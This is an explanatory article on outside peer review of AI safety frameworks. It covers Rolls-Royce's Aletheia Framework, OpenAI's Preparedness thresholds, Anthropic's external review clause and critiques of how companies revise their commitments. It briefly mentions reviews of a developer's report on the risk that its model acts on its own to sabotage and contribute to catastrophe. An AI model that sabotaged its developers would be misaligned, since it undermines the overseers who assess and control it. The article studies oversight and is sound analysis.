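# Peer review of companies' AI safety frameworks by outside experts

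## What peer review of a safety framework means

Peer review of an AI safety framework is criticism by outside experts of a company's safety rules, or of work the company does under them. The company asks for the review and is not bound by the advice. Two rather different groups of companies use it. Rolls-Royce, which makes jet engines and uses AI in product design and supply-chain management, showed its rules to people in other industries and in universities before publishing them in 2020. More recently, frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among them), have asked outsiders to criticise their written arguments about how much risk a model poses. A reviewer may raise a challenge, which is an objection to a claim, method, assumption or omission, or offer a complementary idea, which is a safeguard or test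 the company had not considered.

### What a framework contains

A safety framework is a company's own written rules for judging and controlling the risks of the AI it builds or uses. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) adds that the company should justify its practices by explaining why they keep risk at an acceptable level. This gives a reviewer much more to challenge than rules alone, because the reviewer can show that a stated reason is wrong.

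Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at the risk-management organisation SaferAI, divide a framework into four parts, borrowing from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The parts cover how the company finds risks; how much risk it will accept and how it measures risk; which safeguards it will use; and who makes decisions and who checks them. Under an if-then rule, safeguards of a set strength must be in place if measured risk crosses a set level, and the company should pause if it cannot meet that requirement.

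The industrial example, Rolls-Royce's *The Aletheia Framework* (2020), looks more like an engineer's checklist. It has 32 principles under three headings: social impact, accuracy and trust, and governance. A team that wants to deploy an AI system has to state which parts of the job belong to the human and which to the machine, and name a business owner who is accountable for the outcome. It also has to run a Process Failure Modes and Effects Analysis, a standard engineering exercise that lists the ways a process can go wrong and how badly, and this analysis has to consider hazards to people. Five of the principles call for checks on the running system. In one, the team feeds the system test data for which it already has approved outputs. In another, a separate, already approved method assesses the same data.

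Rolls-Royce's Aletheia Framework covers what goes into the algorithm and what comes out, not its inner workings. According to *The Aletheia Framework 2.0 FAQ*, a team may skip a step that does not apply if it explains why, and the person who signs off the product decides whether the evidence is strong enough.

The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, sets capability thresholds that determine when safeguards are required. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities, excerpts the framework in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). According to those excerpts, OpenAI tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. Each has a "High" and a "Critical" level. A model reaches High in biology and chemistry if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat,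 compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI then commits to not deploying the model until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. A model reaches Critical if, for instance, it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. At that level, OpenAI requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release.

An engineer from another firm can compare the Rolls-Royce checklist with what works at their own firm. A reviewer of OpenAI's framework has to assess a forecast about harm as well as a procedure, because OpenAI wrote its upper thresholds for capabilities that no model had yet shown. The reviewer also has few past accidents to learn from.

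### How frontier frameworks spread

METR introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. In May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit, an international meeting of governments and companies, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks. Four more joined later. By December 2025 METR counted twelve published frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, showed that six signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had published nothing, while IBM had only summarised its existing practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI on devices. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) still used the figure of twelve in September 2026.

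METR found deployment safeguards in all twelve frameworks, but conditions for halting deployment in nine, conditions for halting development in eight, and a plan to draw out a model's full capabilities during testing in only seven. An expert who has reviewed one framework therefore can't assume that the next has the same basic parts.

Companies first published their frameworks voluntarily, but the law now requires some of them to do so. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. Stelling and colleagues put the maximum fine at $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, and note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. In the European Union, companies that sign the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI supply their frameworks to the AI Office. New York and Illinois have followed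 California's approach, according to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026).

Companies also keep revising their frameworks. METR's *Published company policies* lists version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy in February 2026, and by late July the company had reached version 3.4. A review covers one version, so it can be out of date within weeks.

### Design, judgement and compliance

"Reviewing a framework" can mean three separate jobs, and OpenAI's biology threshold shows the difference.

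A reviewer of the *design* asks whether the rule is good, for example whether a novice with a basic technical background is the right person to worry about, or whether the tools of 2021 are still a sensible baseline. Rolls-Royce's review of its Aletheia Framework was of this kind. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) also criticizes design when it says that company frameworks have "weak teeth" because they sometimes lack quantitative thresholds and clear authority to decide, though this criticism was part of a public scoring.

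A reviewer of a *judgement* takes the rule as given and asks whether the company applied it soundly to a particular model. If OpenAI concludes that a model falls short of the High level, for example, the reviewer checks whether the tests involved novices, whether anyone tried hard enough to draw out what the model can do, and whether the results support the conclusion. The review may cover a single test, a risk report (a developer's written argument, with evidence, about how much risk its models pose), or a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use). In March 2026, METR published such a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6.

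*Compliance* means that the company did what its framework says. If OpenAI's framework requires an internal group to approve the threat model for each area, an outside compliance review checks whether the group did so. Unlike peer review, it doesn't judge whether the rules are good, so a company can pass with a framework that commits it to very little. Vague wording makes passing easier because vague commitments are hard to break. Stelling and colleagues found that most developers use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for significant actions, including a pause in development.

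Good results on a framework's design, the company's judgement in applying it, or its compliance do not carry over to the other two. A company may write an excellent framework and then misread its own test results, or follow a poor framework exactly. Anyone can criticise the design from a published text. Stelling and colleagues did so, and they note as a limitation that documented commitments may not reflect what a company does in practice. To assess judgement and compliance, a reviewer usually needs test data, internal records or conversations with staff, and so depends on the company for access.

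### Peer review without an editor

The term "peer review" has prestige because of its use at academic journals, where the process is different. At a journal, an editor who did not write the paper picks the referees, normally keeps their names from the author, and can reject the paper on their advice. A company that commissions a review of its own framework is both author and editor. It picks the reviewers, decides what to send them, reads their comments, and chooses what to publish. It can publish the framework even if the reviewers object to all of it.

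Readers learn less from a company's statement that experts reviewed its safety framework than from an article's publication in a good journal, which shows at least that someone with the power to reject the article chose not to. To get comparable information about the framework, they would need the reviewers' names, their objections and the company's answers.

"Peer" also has a different meaning here. A journal referee is a specialist in the paper's subject. Rolls-Royce wrote that it sent its framework to experts in technology, pharmaceuticals, cars, law and academia "to compare with their own versions", so its peers were largely counterparts with rules of their own. Such comparison is a good way to find what one company lacks and others have, but a poor way to find a gap they all share.

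### Four questions for any outside scrutiny

Companies and critics use "review", "assessment" and "audit" loosely, so readers can't tell much from a report's label about how it was produced. They can learn more by asking who chooses the reviewer, what standard the reviewer uses, what the reviewer can see, and what happens as a result of the findings.

| | Who chooses the reviewer | Yardstick | What the reviewer sees | What follows |
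|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | The company | The reviewer's own expertise, sometimes another organisation's rules | Whatever the company opens | Advice that the company may ignore |
| Standards development | A recognised body, under published rules | Consensus among the participants | Drafts and comments, rarely one company's internal records | A document that many organisations can adopt |
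| Audit | Often the company, sometimes a regulator | Criteria that exist before the work starts | Evidence within an agreed scope, much of it confidential | A formal conclusion |
| Public scoring | The scorers appoint themselves | The scorers' own published criteria | Mostly published documents | A grade, and some pressure on the company's reputation |

The rows describe typical cases, and real arrangements do not always fit one row. Peer review and audit can have the same answer in the first column, since companies commonly hire their own auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for standard terms of engagement, so that companies cannot shop around for a favourable auditor, and for mandatory disclosure of financial ties. An auditor must conclude whether the evidence meets fixed criteria, while a peer reviewer can raise concerns without reaching an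 overall conclusion.

Reviewers' access to information limits what they can assess. Brundage and colleagues observe that most outside assessments of frontier AI rely on public information, which rarely includes the exact conditions of a test or any unfavourable result that the company softened or withheld. A competent reviewer with the test logs may be more useful than a distinguished one with only a published PDF, at least for judging a particular model.

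### The private consultant and the uninvited critic

If a developer pays a consultant to criticise a draft framework and keeps the report private, that still counts as peer review under the definition, because the company asked an outside expert for advice that does not bind it. A private report may well be franker than a public one. But nobody outside the company can tell whether the consultant approved of the draft, so the review gives the public no reason to trust the framework.

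Brundage and colleagues write that when developers give outsiders non-public information, they typically do so under bespoke contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. METR, by contrast, publishes reviews and accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although companies give it access to their models and free usage. Declining payment removes one source of pressure, but METR still depends on the companies to some degree, since a reviewer that lost its access could no longer do much of this work.

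A consultant who writes part of a company's framework cannot also count as its outside reviewer. Campos (2025), in *The EU Code of Practice*, says that SaferAI, which he founded, co-wrote the framework of G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi. SaferAI's public scoring of twelve frameworks (the study by Stelling and colleagues) includes G42's, and readers need to know about SaferAI's role in writing it to weigh that score.

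The academic who criticises a published framework uninvited is the opposite case. Zhu, for example, collected the public versions of the twelve developers' frameworks and followed 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions. Eight of those pairs came with the company's own account of the revision. For 64% of the material changes in those eight pairs, a reader of the account would not learn what had changed. That figure includes changes where the company named only the general class of commitment or did not give the direction of the change. For 30% of the material changes, the account did not mention even the class. Across all twelve pairs, three-quarters of the material changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them.

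In one instance, Google DeepMind removed the numerical example, a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace, from its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, while describing its thresholds as "sharpened" in its announcement. The percentages are less reliable than the quoted passages because language models helped with the classification and no one other than Zhu independently checked it.

These are serious objections to how companies revise their frameworks, and they came from someone no company had selected. But they are not peer review in the sense used here, because no developer asked for them or had agreed to consider them, and Zhu worked only from public documents. From those documents, Zhu can establish that an announcement did not mention a change, but declines to infer why. An invited reviewer could have asked the people who wrote the revision. If Google DeepMind asked Zhu to comment on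 its next draft, the same objection about the missing number would be part of a peer review, though the company could still leave the number out.

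## Rolls-Royce's review of its Aletheia Framework

Rolls-Royce invited outside criticism of its Aletheia Framework before publishing it. In September 2020, three months before publication, Rolls-Royce's chief executive, Warren East, said at London Tech Week that the company had made two breakthroughs in AI ethics. Nearly all the public information about the review comes from Rolls-Royce and does not include the reviewers' own words.

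### From an inspection proposal to a checklist

According to Rolls-Royce (2020), the framework began when someone at the company proposed using robots to inspect critical engine components, and its assurance staff had to work out how to justify it. In UNSW BusinessThink's *Rolls-Royce's Aletheia Framework*, a later interview with an Australian business school, Lee Glazier, who built the framework, traced it instead to worries about job losses from automation. The two accounts are broadly compatible, because Glazier's example also involves inspection. He describes an inspector working by eye in a dark room, and he thinks an employer ought to give that job to a machine if the machine does it as well or better, which would leave the inspector needing other work.

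Glazier's team combined public guidance, such as the EU's ethics guidelines and the Asilomar AI Principles (a list that AI researchers and others agreed on in 2017), with the product-safety rules Rolls-Royce already used for jet engines. Glazier said such guidance generally ran to 100 pages and no data scientist was going to read it, so his team cut it to one page. Staff from ethics, data science, manufacturing and human resources contributed, and the company talked to unions and works councils. In its FAQ, Rolls-Royce credits the unions with helping to create the principles on employees, but it doesn't credit any particular principle to the outside reviewers.

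Nine of the 32 principles concern social impact. They cover retraining, lost skills and harm to suppliers, and they require a business case so that nobody deploys AI for its own sake. Another twelve concern accuracy and trust, including where the training data came from, how sparse the data are, and how much better the AI forecasts than a person. The remaining eleven are about governance and cover personal data, export control, security and accountability. The worksheet has a space beside each principle for evidence, which can range from a paragraph of prose to a link to code.

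Glazier told UNSW BusinessThink that only a tiny fraction of Rolls-Royce's projects require a form after the screening questions. A wrong answer to those questions would therefore let a project avoid all 32 principles.

### The five checks on one inspection

Rolls-Royce has published a completed worksheet for a real tool, the Intelligent Borescope. A borescope is a small camera on a long probe that lets an inspector look inside an engine without taking it apart. The inspector works next to the aircraft, in heat, cold, wind or rain, and has to position the probe and rotate the engine stage by hand. The new tool uses a neural network to pick out features in the images. The inspector selects, adjusts or approves them and then decides what should happen to the engine, which the trade calls "sentencing" it. Rolls-Royce says the tool cuts processing time by more than 75%.

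Suppose an inspector is examining a ring of 60 blades for damage. (The blades and their number are invented, but the safeguards come from the worksheet.)

The *sense check* compares the tool's output with the range of likely outputs. The tool warns the inspector if a result is "out of family" (unlike the usual results) or outside set limits. A crack measured as longer than its blade would trigger the warning, but one measured at half its true length probably would not.

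For the *known-answer test*, staff processed a batch of inspections by hand and kept the results as a benchmark. They can run the tool on the same images repeatedly. If it found twelve damaged blades last month and finds ten today, something has changed. Glazier described a stricter version to TechInformed, for software that works out when engine parts need replacing. That system reprocesses data from half a million flights every 12 minutes, and staff know the right answer to ten decimal places, so he considers it almost impossible for a faulty system to pass. Human measurements of a crack are not that exact, so someone has to decide how far the tool's results may differ from the benchmark. The framework does not set a figure.

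The *independent check* is the hardest to satisfy because it calls for a separate, already approved method. For engine parts, Glazier's team runs the data through different algorithms to see whether the results agree. For the borescope, the worksheet lists four steps: comparing the results with the benchmark, testing their accuracy, trying the tool on images not used in training, and confirming that repeated runs give the same result. These steps are sensible, but they mostly test the tool itself, and the first reuses the benchmark from the known-answer test. The inspector who looks at the images comes closest to a separate method.

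For the *completeness check*, the tool counts the blades it has results for and notifies the inspector if, for example, it has only 59 of the 60. It also shows in red or green which features someone has reviewed and approved.

For *data integrity*, the framework suggests a cyclic redundancy check. A computer calculates a short number from a file before sending it, recalculates the number on arrival, and raises an alarm if the two differ. The evidence given for the borescope tool is a structured file format and a log of which features the tool detected and which the inspector adjusted. The log would help reconstruct what happened, but wouldn't by itself reveal that an image had been corrupted during transfer.

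As Rolls-Royce acknowledges, an alarm from any of the five checks shows only that something has gone wrong, and engineers then have to find the cause. Most of the checks could also miss a type of damage that appears in neither the training images nor the benchmark, if the tool reports the damaged blade as clean. A clean blade is a likely result, the benchmark still gives the right answers, all 60 blades have results, and the files are intact. Only a truly independent check has much chance of catching the error, so the borescope's safety depends heavily on the inspector.

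### What Rolls-Royce has disclosed about the review

Rolls-Royce describes the review as part of its assurance process. In the FAQ, the company writes that the experts compared the framework with their own versions and, "to our surprise", all replied that they had seen nothing as concise and practical, or as advanced on trustworthiness. In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, the company release that accompanied the framework's publication in December 2020, Glazier said the review had made it clear that "no other organisation had progressed as far as we had" and that the framework would work for basically any use of AI.

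The company has given three lists of the sectors that took part, and no two are the same.

| Sector | Announcement, September 2020 | Release, December 2020 | FAQ for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology firms | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pharmaceuticals | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Academia | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Automotive | Yes | No | Yes |
| Government | Yes | Yes | No |
| Healthcare | No | Yes | No |
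| Law | No | No | Yes |

Only three of the seven sectors appear in every list, and a reader can't tell whether a lawyer or a government official ever saw the draft. The lists may vary for innocent reasons. More people may have commented between September and December, or different press officers may have shortened one long list in their own ways.

Rolls-Royce appears not to have published any reviewer's name, the number of reviewers, or any of the questions it asked them or the comments they made. It has not said whether anyone objected, or whether it changed the text before publication as a result. Rolls-Royce's *Our AI ethics breakthrough stems from our strong safety culture* lists "open challenge" among the habits behind the framework, but outsiders can't read any challenges from the review.

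Rolls-Royce (2021) names one commenter, Lord Clement-Jones, who chaired the Institute for Ethical AI in Education. It quotes him as saying in December 2021 that he had commented on "the original version", but does not say whether he took part in the 2020 review or commented after publication. His institute later adapted the framework for schools and universities, so he evidently found it useful, but the company does not report what his comments were.

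Rolls-Royce shared the framework with UNESCO, whose assistant director-general, Gabriela Ramos, confirmed "an initial exchange" but gave no opinion of the text. The framework is also in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, with a description in the company's own words and a notice that the OECD has not vetted or endorsed the tools it lists.

### Does "nothing as advanced" make it a breakthrough?

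When the FAQ asks why Rolls-Royce calls the framework breakthrough work, the company answers with the reviewers' verdict. Set out in steps, the argument is roughly this:

1. Rolls-Royce asked experts in several sectors to compare the framework with their own versions.
2. All of them replied that they had seen nothing as concise and practical, or as advanced on trustworthiness.
3. If another organisation had gone further, these experts would have known about it.
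4. So no other organisation had gone further.
5. A framework that has gone further than all others is a breakthrough.

The company states steps 1, 2 and 4. It needs steps 3 and 5 to reach the conclusion, and doesn't argue for either.

Step 1 is plausible, and nothing contradicts it. But Rolls-Royce invited the reviewers, and those who accepted may have been friendlier to the company, or more interested in its approach, than experts in general.

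Step 2 depends entirely on the company's summary, which may be accurate but could still leave out criticism. If a reviewer called the framework the most practical one available and then added three pages of objections, Rolls-Royce could truthfully quote the praise alone. The company also hasn't said how many reviewers there were, and unanimous praise is weaker evidence if it came from only a few people.

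Step 3 is weaker because an expert at a drug company knows only that company's rules and whatever other organisations have published. In 2020 many firms kept their internal AI procedures private, as Rolls-Royce had until then, so a better one could easily have existed at a firm where none of the reviewers worked. The reviewers could honestly say they had not seen one, but that doesn't justify Glazier's claim that "no other organisation" had one.

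Step 5 is the most serious problem, because a framework can be new without being good enough. Rolls-Royce says there was a big gap in practical AI ethics procedures in 2020, and the most advanced procedure in an almost empty field may still be inadequate. In the text that the company published after the review, the principle on algorithms required a team only to state where they came from. A year later Rolls-Royce added a duty to assess them for bias or discrimination. So the reviewers could sincerely rate the framework ahead of everything they knew on trustworthiness while it still lacked a safeguard that Rolls-Royce soon thought necessary.

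The company also concluded that the framework suits different kinds of system. RCR Wireless, a trade publication, reported in September 2020 that the same steps were meant to work for both sifting CVs and safety-critical processes. Establishing that requires trying the steps on a different kind of system, not just comparing documents. The first published trials outside Rolls-Royce's own industry came later, in music and cancer care.

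If the reviewers said what Rolls-Royce reports, their verdict supports the smaller claim that the company had not overlooked a better procedure already in use where the reviewers worked. That is useful to know before publishing and easy to find out. But Rolls-Royce doesn't say that it also asked the reviewers how a cracked blade could get past all five checks, which would have been more likely to reveal a gap.

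### The company's reply

Rolls-Royce responds to such doubts by saying that it published the framework so that others could criticise it. In its December 2020 release, it invited critique from the worldwide AI community. Caroline Gorski, who ran the company's data innovation unit, had said in September that "we haven't solved all of AI's challenges", and in 2021 she repeated that the framework didn't have all the answers. Gorski (2021), in *Updated AI ethics toolkit publishing in December*, also reported nearly 2,000 downloads in about the first nine months.

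Publishing the framework is a good reply to the charge that nobody can examine it. Anyone can now do what the reviewers did, and the comparisons in this section depend on that openness. Publication is less helpful for judging the review itself, because the final text doesn't show what reviewers said about the draft. And Gorski still relied on the first review in 2021, when she wrote that it and the year's later discussions "strongly indicate that we are at the leading edge".

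According to the framework's web page, Rolls-Royce uses a Creative Commons licence that lets people share the document but not distribute altered versions. A critic may therefore publish a list of faults, but needs the company's permission to circulate a corrected text. On the same page, Rolls-Royce disclaims any warranty that the guide is accurate, complete or fit for its purpose. Such disclaimers are normal for free documents, but this one is somewhat at odds with East's foreword, which promises that organisations following the checks "can be sure that their AI project is fair, trustworthy and ethical".

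### What changed in version 2.0

Rolls-Royce released the second version, *The Aletheia Framework 2.0*, in December 2021. It changed more than half of the principles in the 2020 booklet, though many of the changes are slight. The table lists those with the most effect.

| Principle | Version 1.0 (2020) | Version 2.0 (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| 1, benefits | Improve employees' well-being | Improve the well-being of employees, the general public or both |
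| 6 and 7, supply chain | Consider harm to outside suppliers | Consider suppliers and, where appropriate, customers |
| 10, safety | Carry out a Process Failure Modes and Effects Analysis | Carry out "a formal risk analysis" |
| 11, algorithms | State where they came from | State where they came from and assess them for bias or discrimination |
| 12, training data | State where they came from | Also make sure they are representative and of good quality |
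| 18, independent check | Assess the same data by a separate method | Assess a proportion of the data, and a human may do it |
| 28, confidential information | Get approval from a certified IT security expert | Get approval from an IT security expert |

Version 2.0 requires more on bias, data quality and people outside the company, but less on risk analysis, independent checking and the security expert's qualifications. Some of the looser requirements may make the framework easier to use outside manufacturing. Failure modes analysis is a manufacturing method that a music company would struggle to apply, and checking a well-chosen sample may be all that a hospital has the resources to do. However, version 2.0 sets no minimum sample size, so a team could claim to have satisfied principle 18 after checking one blade in a thousand.

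The largest addition, the bias module, was Rolls-Royce's own work. Gorski names Glazier as its creator and mentions it separately from the outside critique. The module is a spreadsheet that teams work through to find and reduce the risk of bias in a system's requirements, algorithms and data. Rolls-Royce says it adapts an established method for managing risk in complex and novel systems. The new wording of principle 11 refers to the module, so that change very probably came from inside the company too.

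Rolls-Royce credits outsiders only in general terms. It says it worked with Musiio, a start-up whose AI labels music, and a group of cancer specialists to test how the framework performed and how it could be more flexible and easier to use. It says version 2.0 includes "all these lessons" but doesn't list them. Some edits, such as the broader term for risk analysis and the new attention to customers and the public, look like the result of those trials, but this is a guess from the wording, and Rolls-Royce could have made them without outside input.

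### What cancer specialists and a music start-up added

The oncology version shows much more clearly what outside experts can contribute, because their wording survives. According to Rolls-Royce's *Helping guide AI ethics in oncology and beyond*, the collaboration began when Matthew Katz, a cancer doctor in Massachusetts, heard a BBC radio item about the framework on his drive to work in December 2020 and contacted the company. Manchester Cancer Research Centre's *The ALETHEIA framework in radiation oncology* traces it to an exchange on Twitter. Marianne Aznar of the University of Manchester joined Katz, along with specialists from Cambridge, London, Florida and Texas. Members of the group also wrote a paper with Rolls-Royce on safe and ethical AI in radiotherapy.

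Much of their version replaces employees and suppliers with patients and clinicians, and it marks export control as not applicable. But several lines add ideas that the original lacks. The principle on frequent communication now includes a warning about "excessive alert or signal fatigue", the tendency of busy staff to ignore a system that interrupts them too often. They also recommend ethnographic studies, in which researchers watch people at work, to find out whether an AI system really improves care. And they ask for openness about whether nomograms, charts that doctors use to predict how a patient will fare, apply to populations other than the one they were based on.

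The outside expert's ideas improved the framework for hospitals, but the general text of version 2.0, which engineers use, includes none of them. Alert fatigue is surely also a danger for an engine inspector whose tool keeps flashing warnings.

Aznar valued the framework's attention to AI's effects on the workforce, which she told the Manchester centre was unusual. That part of the framework grew out of the talks with unions. She also said human checks were difficult because reviewing an AI system's radiotherapy work still took almost as long as doing it from scratch, yet people who come to trust an automated system tend to stop watching it closely. Having people check only a sample of the results, as version 2.0 allows, saves time, but they may still stop paying close attention.

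Musiio's worksheet shows how the framework handles a principle that a company cannot meet. The start-up wrote that it couldn't afford an outside security expert and worried about exposing its intellectual property, so one of its two founders would look after security until a later round of funding. In the FAQ, Rolls-Royce presents this as an acceptable use of the framework because Musiio explained the omission. That's a reasonable way to get a small firm to think about security, but it means that a completed worksheet doesn't show that the company has satisfied all the principles.

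### Two principles with the same wording

Version 2.0 appears to contain an editing mistake. Principle 28, on confidential information, requires a team to declare all such information to an IT security expert, discuss it with that person and get approval for the protections. Principle 29, headed "Cyber security", repeats the same sentence exactly. The 2020 booklet had a separate rule there that required a certified expert to assess and approve all systems. Version 2.0 therefore has 32 numbered principles but only 31 different requirements, and is missing the rule on the security of systems as a whole.

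The duplication is in the completed worksheets as well as the booklet. Rolls-Royce's copy of the Musiio worksheet repeats the sentence, and Musiio answered the second instance with "As above, 28". The borescope worksheet also repeats it, but the engineers answered principle 29 by saying that "all systems" go through the company's information assurance process. That answer fits the old rule, so they may have been working from the earlier text or from memory. Rolls-Royce's oncology version avoids the problem because it still includes the instruction to have an IT security expert assess and approve all systems.

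The wording was correct in the version published after the 2020 review, so those reviewers are not to blame. Everyone who handled version 2.0 missed the mistake, including the collaborators who had filled in the form. A reviewer assigned to compare the two versions line by line would have found it in an afternoon. In May 2026 the framework's web page still offered version 2.0 as the current edition.

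### QA4AI and the certification of safety-critical AI

A human inspector makes the final decision with the borescope, but Glazier's later work concerns AI that would act without one, in processes where an error could kill people. He told UNSW BusinessThink that he was planning six frameworks. Aletheia, the free one, covered ethics, and the other five would provide a route to certification, a formal statement by an outside body that a system meets a standard. He had discussed the approach with three regulators and the UK's Ministry of Defence, and described the regulators as very positive. As with the 2020 verdict, the public knows of the outsiders' approval only from the company.

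There is little public information about what happened after that. A 2023 speaker biography on an OECD events page credits Glazier with extending Aletheia into "a complete assurance process for safety critical AI". A 2024 biography from MIT Technology Review describes QA4AI as a governance system that Rolls-Royce "proposed" to use for assuring fully automated AI, potentially in safety-critical settings. Neither biography mentions a regulator's approval.

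Rolls-Royce does not seem to have published QA4AI or any of the five additional frameworks, and no regulator seems to have announced that it accepts them. In May 2026, the documents on the Aletheia page were the ethical framework, its bias tool, guides and worked examples. Regulators also have other material to consider. MAA (2025), a notice from the UK's military aviation regulator, lists several assurance methods, including a joint aviation standard that was still in development.

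## How companies choose reviewers and what they let them see

Rolls-Royce showed its reviewers a draft and later published its own summary of their views. Some AI developers have since let reviewers read internal documents and publish their own conclusions, while others have disclosed little more than the reviewer's name.

### Private advice, panels, public reviews and open comment

A company can consult outsiders privately while its framework is still a draft. G42 consulted METR and SaferAI before launching its framework (Cabral, *Abu Dhabi's G42 launches AI safety framework amid global concern*, 6 February 2025). On its website, G42 says it built the framework "in collaboration with SaferAI and METR". In its press release, G42 credits both organisations with insights that helped shape its governance and risk mitigation, while Finance Middle East's *Abu Dhabi's G42 unveils AI safety framework*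 mentions guidance on mitigation. SaferAI's founder goes further, saying that SaferAI co-wrote the text.

Readers can't tell from these descriptions what either organisation objected to or whether G42 took the advice. METR offers help to any frontier lab considering a safety policy, and warns that including a policy in its public list is not an endorsement. So METR's name in the announcement shows that G42 asked for advice, but not that METR liked the result.

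A standing panel advises a company repeatedly. Merck KGaA, the German drug and chemicals group, has one for digital ethics. Panel members can ask what happened to their previous advice, unlike someone who reads a single draft. But they may become attached to the company or to the appointment, especially if it is paid.

In a commissioned public review, the company asks an outside organisation to publish its criticism. Anthropic did this in 2025 with a pilot report on sabotage risk, the risk that a model acting on its own contributes to a later catastrophe. METR read the report before publication and wrote a public review of it.

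Finally, a company can publish its framework and wait for readers' comments. Anthropic reports that readers of version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, noted two places where the wording could be clearer, and that it revised both in version 3.1. One was the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The old wording could mean that AI doubles the overall pace of progress, or only that it doubles the productivity of researchers. Anthropic chose the first meaning. It doesn't name the readers, but it does document what changed and why, which Rolls-Royce's review lacks. The change matters in practice because the same threshold now helps decide when Anthropic must commission an outside review.

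### The external review clause in Anthropic's policy

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from July 2026, has a section on external review of the company's risk reports. The table gives its wording on the main points. "Will" on its own is a promise and "may" keeps an option open, but the wording is often somewhere in between. "The Trust" is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from management that helps choose the company's directors.

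| Subject | Anthropic's wording | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Public review as a regular practice | "will work toward a practice of seeking comprehensive, public external review" | An aim, with no date |
| Heavily redacted report on a highly capable model | "will complete a full external review process" | A promise |
| Request from the Trust | "will conduct a public or private external review" | A promise, but the review may stay private |
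| Informal feedback on a draft | "will usually also seek feedback from trusted external parties" | A habit, with exceptions |
| Finishing the review before the board's own | "will try to work toward" this and "may require this later" | An attempt |
| Reviewers' follow-up questions | "expect that we will also invest some time in answering" | An expectation |
| Reviewers' freedom, apart from confidential information | "will not be restricted in what they can publish" | A promise |

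Anthropic has to commission a full public review only if a risk report covers a model that Anthropic concludes has crossed its threshold for automated AI research, and if the public version omits so much that a reader couldn't meaningfully assess whether the conclusions are right. Anthropic can therefore avoid the obligation by publishing more. This seems sensible, since the public gets either the important evidence or the opinion of an outsider who has seen it. The chief executive, the responsible scaling officer (who runs the policy), the board and the Trust can each judge a report to be significantly redacted. At least 200 employees also see the full text and can object.

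The capability condition is harder to apply. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic wrote in an amended prospectus on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold, based on the models it expects and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 (the safety document released with the model) that it didn't think this model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true. But the review clause refers to a model that crosses the threshold, so on a literal reading a forecast about the whole company doesn't trigger it. Anthropic could say that it has met its own threshold and still not have to commission a review unless the Trust asks for one.

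In July Anthropic had already excluded another case, in which AI tools make its researchers much faster but other sources of progress, such as growth in computing power, slow enough to cancel the gain. Because the overall pace would stay constant, Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed.

#### Who may review, and when

Anthropic selects the reviewers, but since April 2026 it has needed the Trust's approval. The reviewing organisation, the people who do the work and their managers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. Those people and their managers also may not have close personal relationships with anyone at the company. The rule on commercial dependence is looser. Anthropic's example of an unsuitable reviewer is a team that relies completely on AI companies for its income and standing, so a consultancy that earned 90% of its income from AI developers might qualify.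 The policy's section on reviewers has no explicit rule on whether Anthropic may pay them.

METR, which takes no payment for its assessments, would pass these tests more easily than most. But NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR uses the access and tokens (units of model use) that companies give it for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations.

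Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer normally approve the risk report before the board sees it. Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of submitting it to the board and the Trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days. The formal review will therefore usually come too late to affect their decision, although informal feedback on a draft may reach them in time. Reviewers get a version with only the redactions that the law or Anthropic's legal rights require. But since July Anthropic may divide the sections among several reviewers, and if it does, perhaps no outsider will read the whole argument.

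Anthropic asks reviewers to explain where they disagree and to recommend ways of reducing risk. In the external review section, it does not promise to answer them or to say which recommendations it accepts. Readers could learn of a serious objection without ever finding out what the company thought of it.

#### How much the soft wording matters

The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that version 3.0's "fundamental design principle is flexibility" and that the change from the previous version broke promises many people had relied on. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, is more sympathetic in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow in practice, but notes that risk reports still rely largely on self-reporting.

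GovAI's defence works best for promises that could put a company at a serious disadvantage to its competitors, such as a promise to pause development. An outside review carries much less of that risk. Anthropic gives a different reason for caution, that no well-established organisations or procedures exist for such reviews. This was a fair point at first, but it has become weaker. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it has worked with METR on several reviews over the past year.

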